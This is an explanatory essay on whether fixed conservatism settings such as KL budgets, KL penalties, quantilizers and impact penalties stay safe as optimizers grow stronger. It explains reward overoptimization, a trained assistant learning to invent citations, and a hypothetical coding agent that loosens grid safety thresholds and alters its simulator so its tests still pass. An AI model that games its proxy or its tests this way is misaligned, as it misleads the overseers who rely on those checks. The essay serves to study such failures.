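# Does a Fixed Conservatism Setting Stay Safe as the Optimizer Gets More Capable?

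## What is a conservatism setting, and what would it mean for one to stay safe?

A conservatism setting is a number that an AI system's designers fix to limit how far an optimizer may depart from safe or familiar behaviour. The optimizer can be a training algorithm that adjusts a language model, a program that generates a thousand answers and keeps the best one, or an agent that plans its own actions. Each searches for behaviour that earns a high score, but the score only approximates what the designers want, so a search without limits can produce behaviour they never intended. Proposed limits include a cap on how much training may change a model, a rule that the agent choose at random among good options, a penalty for side effects, and a margin that a plan must clear before the agent acts on it. Designers usually choose the number by trying values on the system they have, but that number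 may not stay safe as the optimizer becomes more capable.

### A score that is slightly wrong

Suppose a company has a pretrained language model that behaves acceptably and wants it to answer research questions. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters liked answers with citations and seldom checked that the cited works exist, the reward model will score a convincing citation highly, whether it is real or invented.

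The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the company wants, correct and honest answers, and nobody can compute it directly. In experiments, researchers often substitute the score of a large, fixed reward model, which they call the gold reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs in each situation. The pretrained model is the base policy, and designers measure departures from it.

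A proxy can track the designer's aim under ordinary behaviour and stop tracking it once a policy is trained to maximize the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that this happens because designers imagine a range of ordinary behaviour and pick a score that tracks their aim within that range. In a traffic simulator, for example, average vehicle speed correlated with short commutes under a policy modelled on human drivers. Under a policy trained to maximize speed, the correlation broke down and total commute time was worse than under the human-like policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same problem in language models. As the optimizer pushes the proxy reward up, the true reward rises at first, then falls past some point. Overoptimization is the regime past that point, where raising the proxy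 reward further lowers the true reward.

### Measuring the distance from the base policy

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

summed over all outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the base policy. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

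Suppose the base policy invents a citation in 1% of its answers and the trained policy does so in 10%. If we sort answers only by whether they contain an invented citation, the divergence is 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats. It would be 1.61 nats if the trained policy invented a citation in 50% of its answers, and 4.61 nats if it did so every time. Because the divergence is an average, it can be small even when the density ratio is large for some answers. At 0.144 nats, answers with invented citations are already ten times as common as under the base policy.

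*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains the KL divergence in terms of an observer who tries to tell from outputs whether the new policy or the base policy wrote them. If the new policy did, the KL divergence is how much evidence of this the observer can expect to collect.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the example changes it to 0.071 nats. In the order that designers use, the divergence is large when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does, and infinite if the base policy never does it. Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the base policy but far from the people it imitates, who are often the ones designers trust. Suppose the experts whose writing the base policy learned from never invent a citation, but the base policy does so in 1% of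 answers because it has not seen enough data to rule this out. A trained policy that behaves the same way is zero nats from the base policy and infinitely far from the experts.

### Four kinds of setting

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, a is an action or answer, a₀ is a safe default, and I(a) is some measure of how much a changes the world.

| Setting | Rule | Unit | More cautious when |
|---|---|---|---|
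| KL budget K | maximize the average of r̂ subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K | nats | K is smaller |
| KL penalty coefficient β | maximize the average of r̂ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) | proxy reward per nat | β is larger |
| Quantile q | π(a) = π₀(a)/q for a in the best fraction q, otherwise 0 | a fraction | q is larger |
| Impact weight λ | maximize r̂(a) − λ · I(a) | proxy reward per unit of impact | λ is larger |
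| Pessimism margin m | act on a only if r̂(a) − r̂(a₀) > m | proxy reward | m is larger |

The KL budget and the KL penalty are two forms of one idea. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the budget, which is a hard cap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as the form RLHF typically includes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes β as the reward needed to justify a given departure from the base model. At β = 0.5, moving from 1% to 10% invented citations incurs a penalty of 0.072 points of proxy reward, so the move is favored if it raises the average score by more than that. A large enough gain in score can therefore justify any departure with a finite KL, whereas a budget forbids every departure beyond its cap.

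A quantilizer is an agent that follows the quantile rule. It ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, then samples from the best fraction q in proportion to how likely the base policy was to take each one. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports this bound for Jessica Taylor's original proposal. A bound that limits expected harm to a multiple of the base policy's is a base-relative guarantee.

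An impact weight needs no base policy. It scales a penalty for changing the world, which is subtracted from the AI's reward for its goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) sets out this general form and adds that the reward should have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, or the AI may accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. Much depends on how one measures impact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals.

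The pessimism margin is meant to guard against estimation errors. The company might keep a standard answer it knows is harmless and replace it only when the reward model rates a new answer at least half a point higher. As long as the estimated gain is off by less than half a point, every replacement is a real improvement. Aouad and colleagues mention pessimistic reward estimates among the methods that reduce overoptimization.

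Not every developer uses this kind of limit. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, leaves out the KL term because such a model may move far from where it started, and it takes its reward from a rule that checks the final answer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it made training more stable. The example of the company with the reward model describes RLHF well, but it is less accurate for training on problems with checkable answers.

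### Three ways to become more capable

"More capable" can mean at least three things, and a conservatism setting may withstand one of them and fail under another.

The optimizer may search harder over the same options, which means coming closer to the best proxy score that its limits allow. The simplest search method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues give its KL divergence from the base policy as ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. They ran the method up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Raising n therefore improves the search and also moves the policy further from the base. A fixed budget of 6 nats would stop best-of-n a little above n = 1,000, but a better search method could still be used to look for a higher-scoring policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues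 found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They also warn that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small budget.

The agent may also learn more about the world or gain new means of acting on it. Its reach is the set of plans and outcomes it can foresee and bring about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model capability as knowledge of the environment. The agent knows which policies lead to which outcomes and chooses the policy whose outcomes the proxy ranks highest. A policy without that knowledge, such as a randomly initialized neural network, does little good or harm. For example, a coding agent at an electricity provider that acts at random is unlikely to get even one code change accepted, let alone damage the grid, so in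 their account the danger comes with competence. The research assistant's reach would also grow if it could publish web pages, because it could then put up a page that backs its invented source.

Or the company may replace the base model with a better one. The new model might invent citations in one answer out of a thousand, or invent ones that are harder to detect. Either way, the reference point has changed. Gao and colleagues varied this separately, comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model.

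These changes affect different parts of the formulas. A KL budget defines a set of permitted policies. Stronger search brings the optimizer closer to the highest-scoring policy in that set but doesn't change the set, so a bound on how bad any permitted policy could be still holds. A new base model moves the centre of the set, so the old bound no longer applies. An impact weight or a pessimism margin is more likely to fail when the optimizer's reach grows, because both are amounts of proxy reward. For example, a margin of 3 points blocks a plan that gains 2 points over the default, but not a newly available plan that gains 50. A new generation of models tends to bring all three changes at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one broke a setting.

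### What exactly stays fixed

"The same setting" is ambiguous too, because a number can stay fixed while the total divergence it allows changes. The KL penalty in RLHF is usually applied per token, the short chunks of text that a model writes one at a time, and the divergence of a whole output is the expected sum over its tokens. A limit of 0.05 nats per token therefore allows 10 nats on a 200-token answer and 1,000 nats on a 20,000-token agent session.

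The effect of a fixed β also depends on the units of reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(r̂/β) and then normalizes. Suppose the base model invents citations in 1% of answers, an invented citation earns one extra point, and β is 0.5. The best policy then invents citations in 7% of answers. If a new reward model has a scale twice as wide, the same citation earns two points and the share rises to 36% with β unchanged. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for the impact weight λ. If the goal's reward is multiplied by c, λ must also be multiplied by c to keep behaviour the same. The reference policy can change too. *Scaling Up RL* describes training runs in which the KL penalty came to dominate and progress slowed, so the reference policy was periodically reset to a recent snapshot of the model.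 After each reset, the same β no longer penalizes the distance the model had already moved.

A designer may instead fix the procedure and let the number change. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL target. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget K grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Their rule has no term for search strength because they derive it for an optimizer that already finds the best policy within the budget. For the impact weight, Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful, so the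 same procedure can give a different λ for every agent.

### Robustness to scale

Whether a setting stays safe also depends on what counts as safe. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a system has hacked its reward if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below what the base policy earned. Overoptimization starts earlier, at the peak of true reward, and a policy slightly past the peak may still be better than the base policy. Marklund and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe no higher than the value of a policy that knows nothing, and above the value one can expect from a capable agent with an arbitrary goal. A setting can fail the strictest of these standards and pass the loosest, so "stays safe" is ambiguous without a stated standard.

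We can judge a conservatism setting by the standard in *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018), which is that a proposal for an AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capability changes. One of the three cases Garrabrant separates is robustness to scaling up, which means that the design does not depend on the system being too weak to break it. One way to check this is to ask what would happen if the system really did maximize whatever it is optimizing. For a KL budget K, that means assuming the optimizer finds the highest-scoring policy within K.

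A design is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the system being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that acts on its predictions of what humans would approve, which works if the predictions are perfect but may go badly wrong if they are merely good. An impact penalty has a similar weakness, since an agent that cannot foresee a side effect will not include it in the penalty.

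A design is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. If one part proposes plans and another checks them, a stronger proposer may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A commenter on the post, adamShimi, doubted that this case is as fundamental as the other two, arguing that there is no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when the same method trains both. RLHF gives some reason to keep the case, since developers can improve the policy or the reward model without improving the other. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while performance held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. A value of β that is harmless with a strong reward model can therefore be too low with a weak one.

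Garrabrant writes that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that people may have to depend on systems that lack it, provided they know this and take care not to push those systems too far. He still worries about such plans, partly because he thinks AI is early on its growth curve, so the scaled-up versions will get built. If a company's KL budget isn't robust to scale, the company would need to know roughly how capable an optimizer can become before the budget stops being safe, and keep its optimizer below that level.

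## Why might a more capable optimizer make an unchanged setting unsafe?

A conservatism setting rules out some policies and permits the rest. When designers test the setting, they see only the permitted policies that their current optimizer finds. A stronger optimizer may find others, so a setting can pass its tests and still permit a dangerous policy.

### What a setting permits and what the optimizer finds

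A hard limit such as a KL budget permits the same set of policies however well the optimizer searches.

1. A weak search stops at a permitted policy that scores moderately well, while a stronger one ends closer to the top.
2. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, so the proxy's errors tend to be largest near the top.
3. A good record under weak search is therefore poor evidence about the policies that a stronger search would find.

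Suppose the company caps its research assistant at 6 nats. In one answer out of 100,000, the base policy writes a string that the reward model scores far above any honest answer. With best-of-10, about one answer in 10,000 contains the string, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With best-of-1,000, which uses about 5.9 nats, the share rises to 1%. But the 6-nat cap also allows a policy that writes the string in 58% of its answers. An optimizer strong enough to find that policy would still be within the limit the company tested.

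The same argument applies to the KL penalty. A weak optimizer doesn't reach the best policy under the penalty, so we learn little about how that policy behaves by testing with a weak optimizer.

The argument depends on the claim that the proxy's errors are largest among the policies it scores highest. If the reward model were nearly right about every permitted policy, a stronger search would give better answers. Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. This record does not settle whether the claim is true, because we would expect it both if optimizers have so far been too weak to find the worst policies and if those policies are rare or not very bad.

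A test that screens agents can similarly let a dangerous one through. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista, Harwood and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly when an agent whose values would lead to catastrophe can get past an imperfect alignment technique. The answer depends on how accurate the technique is and on what the true values are.

### Objectives that leave something out

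*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives one reason to expect trouble when a proxy is pushed close to its maximum. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so raising some eventually requires lowering others. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as resources allow.

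Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' finite attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure.

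Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, drawing equally on the other two, utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5 and the proxy is 10. The proxy can still rise to 14.1, but by then diversity and well-being are at zero and utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value. Designers whose optimizer never pushed the proxy past 10 would have seen only improvement.

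The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Completely optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute then leaves utility below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. They trace the effect to diminishing returns. As an attribute increases, each further unit adds less utility relative to the resources it takes up, so trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being so.

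We can interpret the lowest value an omitted attribute may take as depending partly on what the agent can do. A recommender that can also write posts and message users can do more damage to a community than one that can only reorder posts. On this interpretation, giving the agent more possible actions makes the second condition easier to meet even if the proxy stays the same.

In the model, the proxy does not depend at all on the omitted attributes. A reward model trained on human ratings is a less extreme case, because it probably reflects something about everything the raters noticed. The robot in the model also optimizes without limit, which a conservatism setting is supposed to prevent.

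### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues allow any kind of proxy and ask how much information about the designers' preferences it would need to contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimizes it.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, each policy leads to outcomes with probabilities that depend on the environment. The true reward r\* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The proxy r̂ is whatever approximation of r\* the designers manage to convey, and they must fix it before the agent learns its environment and starts optimizing. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, which makes them "consequentialist" objectives in the paper's terms. The model does not cover objectives that score actions, such as imitating people.

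Suppose the proxy for their coding agent at the electricity provider counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a capable agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could patch the proxy against either trick once they knew of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

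To turn this into a theorem, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. One chooses its policy blindly, knowing nothing about the environment or what the designers want. The other knows the environment perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what the designers want. For example, a humanoid robot run by a random neural network will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random neural network's score for its camera images would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the world that produces them may look nothing like ours. The expected true reward of the best blind policy is called the contemporary value because it represents the world before anyone deploys an AI. The primordial value is the expected true reward from competent pursuit of the best unrelated goal. They assume that the primordial value lies far below the contemporary value, with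 the threshold for catastrophe in between.

Their main theorem bounds the mutual information between r\* and r̂, which is a lower limit on the number of bits the designers must supply. If the agent's expected true reward is at least the safety threshold T, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(T ‖ A).

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the true reward under that unrelated goal. D(T ‖ A) is the KL divergence, this time in bits, between a coin with probability T of heads and one with probability A.

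A toy problem shows where the formula comes from. It has infinitely many outcomes, each either safe (true reward 1) or unsafe (true reward 0). Suppose each is safe with probability one in 1,000 and attainable with probability one in a billion, all independently. Marklund and colleagues assume that blindly chosen policies are safe much more often than one time in 1,000, say 90% of the time. An agent with an unrelated goal picks among the attainable outcomes without regard to safety, so its outcome is safe one time in 1,000.

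Now suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion bins, and only the outcomes in one randomly drawn bin are attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that bin. Since the designers write the proxy before the draw, they need the top-ranked outcome to be safe in a good share of all the bins. A proxy that contains no information about r\* achieves this in one bin out of 1,000. Raising the share to one in two takes at least 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits per bin. Concentrating on some of the bins does not lower the total, because the number of bits needed per bin is a convex function of the success rate. Information about one bin doesn't help with the others, so the designers need at least 4 billion bits.

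The factor 1/p is therefore roughly the number of outcomes the proxy must rank. If the agent probably can't reach the first safe outcome the proxy identifies, the proxy must also rank a second, a third and so on, until one is attainable.

A rater who compares two answers gives at most one bit of information about their preferences, so the toy company would need 4 billion comparisons. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the requirement is out of reach depends on these rough guesses. Designers can also convey preferences in other ways, such as by starting the reward model from a pretrained language model. Such a model draws on an enormous amount of human writing, which may hold far more information about what people want than the ratings do.

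### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. Real preferences plainly don't work this way, and Marklund and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation. They respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and the true reward is the same within a group but independent between groups. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group.

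Whether this rescues the result depends on whether outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable together. Marklund and colleagues consider a deterministic world in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so grouping doesn't reduce the requirement. But if outcomes are attainable independently of one another, as in the toy problem, and each group contains 10 billion of them, the agent can almost certainly reach some outcome in any given group. Then p is close to 1, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to 4. The theorem no longer gives a reason to think the task is impossible, though 4 bits may still not be enough.

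I think the second case is often closer to the truth. A blackout from loosened thresholds may be as bad as one from a cyberattack, while the agent can cause only one of them. Still, "avoid blackouts" is the easy part of the specification. The proxy also has to cover everything the agent might sacrifice to avoid them, and it is much less clear that those things fall into a manageable number of groups.

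The theorem also assumes that the designers' preferences are independent of what the agent can bring about. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that the state of the world carries information about human preferences, since people have long arranged it to suit themselves. People also evolved to want what the planet provides, such as oxygen. The outcomes an agent can easily reach from the current state may therefore be better than a random draw from all conceivable outcomes, at least while the agent makes only small changes.

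Another premise is that a blind policy does little harm. This seems right for a robot that falls over or a coding agent that cannot get a change accepted, but the later paper acknowledges that random actions could be very damaging in some environments. A random controller in a chemical plant would be an example. The premise also poorly describes a language model's starting point. A pretrained model already knows a great deal about the world, so a policy that stays close to it is not blind. Marklund and colleagues interpret the KL penalty as a limit on how much the agent learns about its environment, but the penalty does not remove what the base policy already knew.

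In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues also revise their definition of catastrophe. The earlier definition relied partly on what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call this problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. They replace the blind policy with the baseline value, which is the value if nobody deploys the agent. They replace the unrelated goal with the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In a small grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance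 of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but η for that accident would be tiny.

The information bound still holds under its own assumptions after the revision. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, any outcome chosen without regard to them has the same expected true reward, so the old and new reference points coincide. Without that assumption, the difference matters, because the old definition treats whatever a competent agent with an unrelated goal would do as the bottom of the scale, while the new one leaves open how bad that would be.

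The agent in the model may also not resemble real systems. Developers usually train a system and then deploy it with frozen parameters, and a frozen system is not explicitly maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

### Finding a limit and keeping it

Marklund and colleagues also analyse an agent with a conservatism setting, a KL penalty for departing from a random choice among the best blind policies. They measure optimization pressure as 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. They prove that, however few bits the designers can supply, the agent beats the contemporary value for some proxy and some 1/β above zero. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the best blind policies sometimes turn out better than others.

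The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus unrelated random noise. When 1/β is zero, the agent follows the reference policy. As 1/β starts to rise, expected true reward rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance of true reward under the reference policy. This variance is positive, so a little optimization helps.

The proof covers only the first small step away from the reference policy and does not establish how far the agent can safely go. It also relies on a proxy whose noise does not favour any particular kind of bad outcome. Raters who like citations and rarely check them, however, give a reward model a consistent bias. If a proxy's bias is strong enough, even the first step could make things worse.

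According to Goldilocks' Law, a suitable β exists for some proxy, given a particular range of environments and a particular set of policies, but the law doesn't guarantee that the same β will keep working if any of these change. The optimal policy scales each plan's probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is here the proxy reward that the agent expects from the plan. That expectation changes as the agent learns. For example, β might be 0.5 and a harmful plan might have a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy. If an agent that understands the electricity grid poorly expects the plan to earn 3 points more than the alternatives, the optimal policy chooses it 0.04% of the time. Once the agent understands the grid better and expects 10 points more, the optimal policy chooses it 99.8% of the time. To keep the share at 0.04%, the company would have to raise β to about 1.7.

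If all blind policies are equally good, the kind of case Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the reference policy gives some probability to every policy. The limited agent then becomes the unlimited one as β approaches zero. Goldilocks' Law and the information bound therefore describe opposite ends of one scale, and neither proof shows where between them the agent stops being safe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come closer to showing how a limit must change with the optimizer. In one of the two remedies they consider, the robot holds every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy also gives the correct value for the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is a real gain, however hard the robot optimizes. But the designers would have to protect a large set of attributes without knowing what is in it.

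The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the time. Near the current state, a gain in such a proxy is also a gain in utility, provided the robot does not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The guarantee also requires that the robot cannot leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review, so its speed multiplied by the time between reviews must stay below the neighbourhood's radius. If reviews every ten days are just frequent enough for one system, a system that changes the world 100 times faster would need one every 2.4 hours.

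## How much harm does a fixed KL limit still allow the strongest optimizer?

A KL budget permits every policy within a fixed distance of the base policy, so the most harm it allows is the harm the worst permitted policy would do. We can work that out without knowing anything about the optimizer. For a KL penalty, the harm allowed also depends on how much proxy reward the optimizer can find.

### A bound that holds for every optimizer

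Let f(y) be any number that depends on the output y, such as its proxy reward or the damage it does, and write E_π[f] for its average under the policy π. The entropy inequality holds for every policy π and every positive number t:

E_π[f] ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(t·f)] ) / t.

The proof uses the same reweighting that Korbak and colleagues use to describe the best policy under a KL penalty, with t in place of 1/β.

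1. Build a comparison policy π_t by multiplying the base probability of each output by exp(t·f(y)). Divide by Z = E_π₀[exp(t·f)] so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Write out the divergence between π and this comparison policy. The logarithm splits into three parts: KL(π ‖ π_t) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − t·E_π[f] + ln Z.
3. A KL divergence is never negative, so t·E_π[f] can be at most KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln Z. Dividing by t gives the inequality.

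The proof does not depend on how the optimizer found π. Under a budget K, we can replace the divergence with K, so the right-hand side depends only on K, the base policy and f. The bound therefore holds for any optimization method, including best-of-n, reinforcement learning and future methods.

The result is simplest when f is Gaussian under the base policy, with standard deviation σ. If f is measured from its average, ln E_π₀[exp(t·f)] is t²σ²/2, so the gain over the base policy is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL limit of 2 nats allows a gain of two standard deviations, and 8 nats allows four. The bound is exact, because shifting the whole distribution up by σ√(2K) gives a KL divergence of K nats.

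For a Gaussian proxy reward, a better search method can gain little at the same KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats and raises the average score by 3.24σ, while no policy at that divergence can raise it by more than 3.44σ. The formula also fits an RLHF result that Korbak and colleagues cite, in which average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

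The same calculation also gives a limit on harm. If the true reward is Gaussian under the base policy, a policy within a KL budget of 8 nats can lower the average reward by at most four standard deviations. This guarantee is weak, because it allows a policy whose average answer is as bad as the worst of 30,000 answers sampled from the base policy.

### Rare catastrophes

The bound is much looser for events that the base policy almost never causes. Suppose the base policy causes a catastrophe with probability p and a new policy does so with probability q. The new policy must then be at least

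q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats from the base policy. It can achieve exactly this by making every catastrophic output more likely by the same factor and every other output less likely by the same factor. The largest q that a budget permits is therefore the one at which this expression equals K.

If p is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat permits a probability of about 0.095, 10 nats permits 0.76, and 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) permits near-certainty. The 58% figure for the research assistant's 6-nat cap came from the same calculation.

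A small KL limit can permit so much harm because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the density ratio, weighted by how often the policy causes the catastrophe. At q = 0.095 the catastrophe is 95,000 times as likely as under the base policy, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and 9.5% of 11.5 is about 1.1 nats. Making the event much rarer under the base policy doesn't help much. If p were one in a billion, a limit of 10 nats would still permit a probability of 0.52.

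A KL limit alone guarantees that a one-in-a-million event becomes at most ten times as likely only if the budget is about 0.000014 nats or less. At that budget, an observer would need about 70,000 outputs to expect one nat of evidence that the policy had changed, so the trained model would hardly differ from its base. A quantilizer avoids this problem by limiting the density ratio directly.

These figures are worst cases, which the strongest optimizer reaches only if the proxy scores the catastrophic outputs highest. If those outputs score no higher than ordinary ones, making them more likely does not raise the policy's proxy score.

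The harm allowed also depends on whether the KL limit applies to each prompt or to the average over prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every prompt. If the limit applies only to the average, an optimizer can copy the base policy on most prompts and use all the allowed divergence on the rest. With an average limit of 0.14 nats, it could make the catastrophe certain on one prompt in 100.

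### Why a penalty is less predictable than a budget

Suppose all ordinary outputs earn the same proxy reward and the catastrophic ones earn g points more. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy causes the catastrophe with probability

p · exp(g/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(g/β)).

The table uses p = one in a million and compares β = 1 with a budget of 1 nat.

| Proxy gain g | Catastrophe probability, β = 1 | Divergence used, β = 1 | Catastrophe probability, K = 1 nat |
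|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 nats | 0.095 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 6.9 nats | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 13.8 nats | 0.095 |

With a budget of one nat, the best policy uses the whole budget to make the highest-scoring outputs more likely, even when their advantage is small. The penalty is therefore far safer when the gain is 5, and it remains safer until the gain reaches about 11.6. Beyond that, the penalty lets the divergence keep growing, while the budget still holds the probability of those outputs at 0.095.

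The coding agent at the electricity provider became dangerous under a fixed β by learning more, and a stronger search has the same effect. Suppose a weaker search finds a catastrophic output worth 5 extra points, and a stronger search finds an equally rare one worth 14. The rate of catastrophe then rises from about one in 6,700 outputs to more than one in two. With a KL budget, the company could calculate the worst case before training anything. Designers who adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target are in effect using a budget.

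*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) applies the same formula to image generation. When the proxy measured only whether software could read the text in an image, standard training methods produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurry backgrounds. *GARDO* prevented this by applying the KL penalty only to images that the proxy rated much higher than other reward models did, about 10% of the total. This lets the model move further from its base on the remaining images, but the protection depends on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's errors.

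Limiting the proxy reward also makes a penalty more predictable. If no output can score more than B points above the lowest, the best policy makes no output more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before. With B = 5 and β = 1, that factor is about 148, however well the optimizer searches. But a limited reward may no longer express what the designers want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to account for huge gains and losses if its reward is clipped to a fixed range.

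### Heavy-tailed errors

The entropy inequality is useful only if E_π₀[exp(t·f)] is finite for some t > 0. It is infinite for every t > 0 if f is heavy-tailed under π₀, meaning that the probability of f exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme values of a heavy-tailed distribution are therefore rare, but not extremely rare. Stock returns are a common example.

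In that case the guarantee itself fails, not just its proof. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target. Their construction picks a high threshold x and raises the probability of scoring above x to c/x, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, because the policy scores above x a fraction c/x of the time. As x grows, the policy deviates from the base policy less often, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

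For example, suppose the probability that the proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Its average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Setting c = 10 raises the average to about 16.5. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats with x = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats with x = 1,000,000. If the proxy reward were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise its average by at most 0.02.

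Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, which add one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. They call the resulting failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this failure, the policy earns an enormous proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the base policy's. If the true reward is light-tailed, the entropy inequality implies that a policy almost zero nats from the base policy can't do much worse than it either, so the company would have wasted its training run but not harmed anyone.

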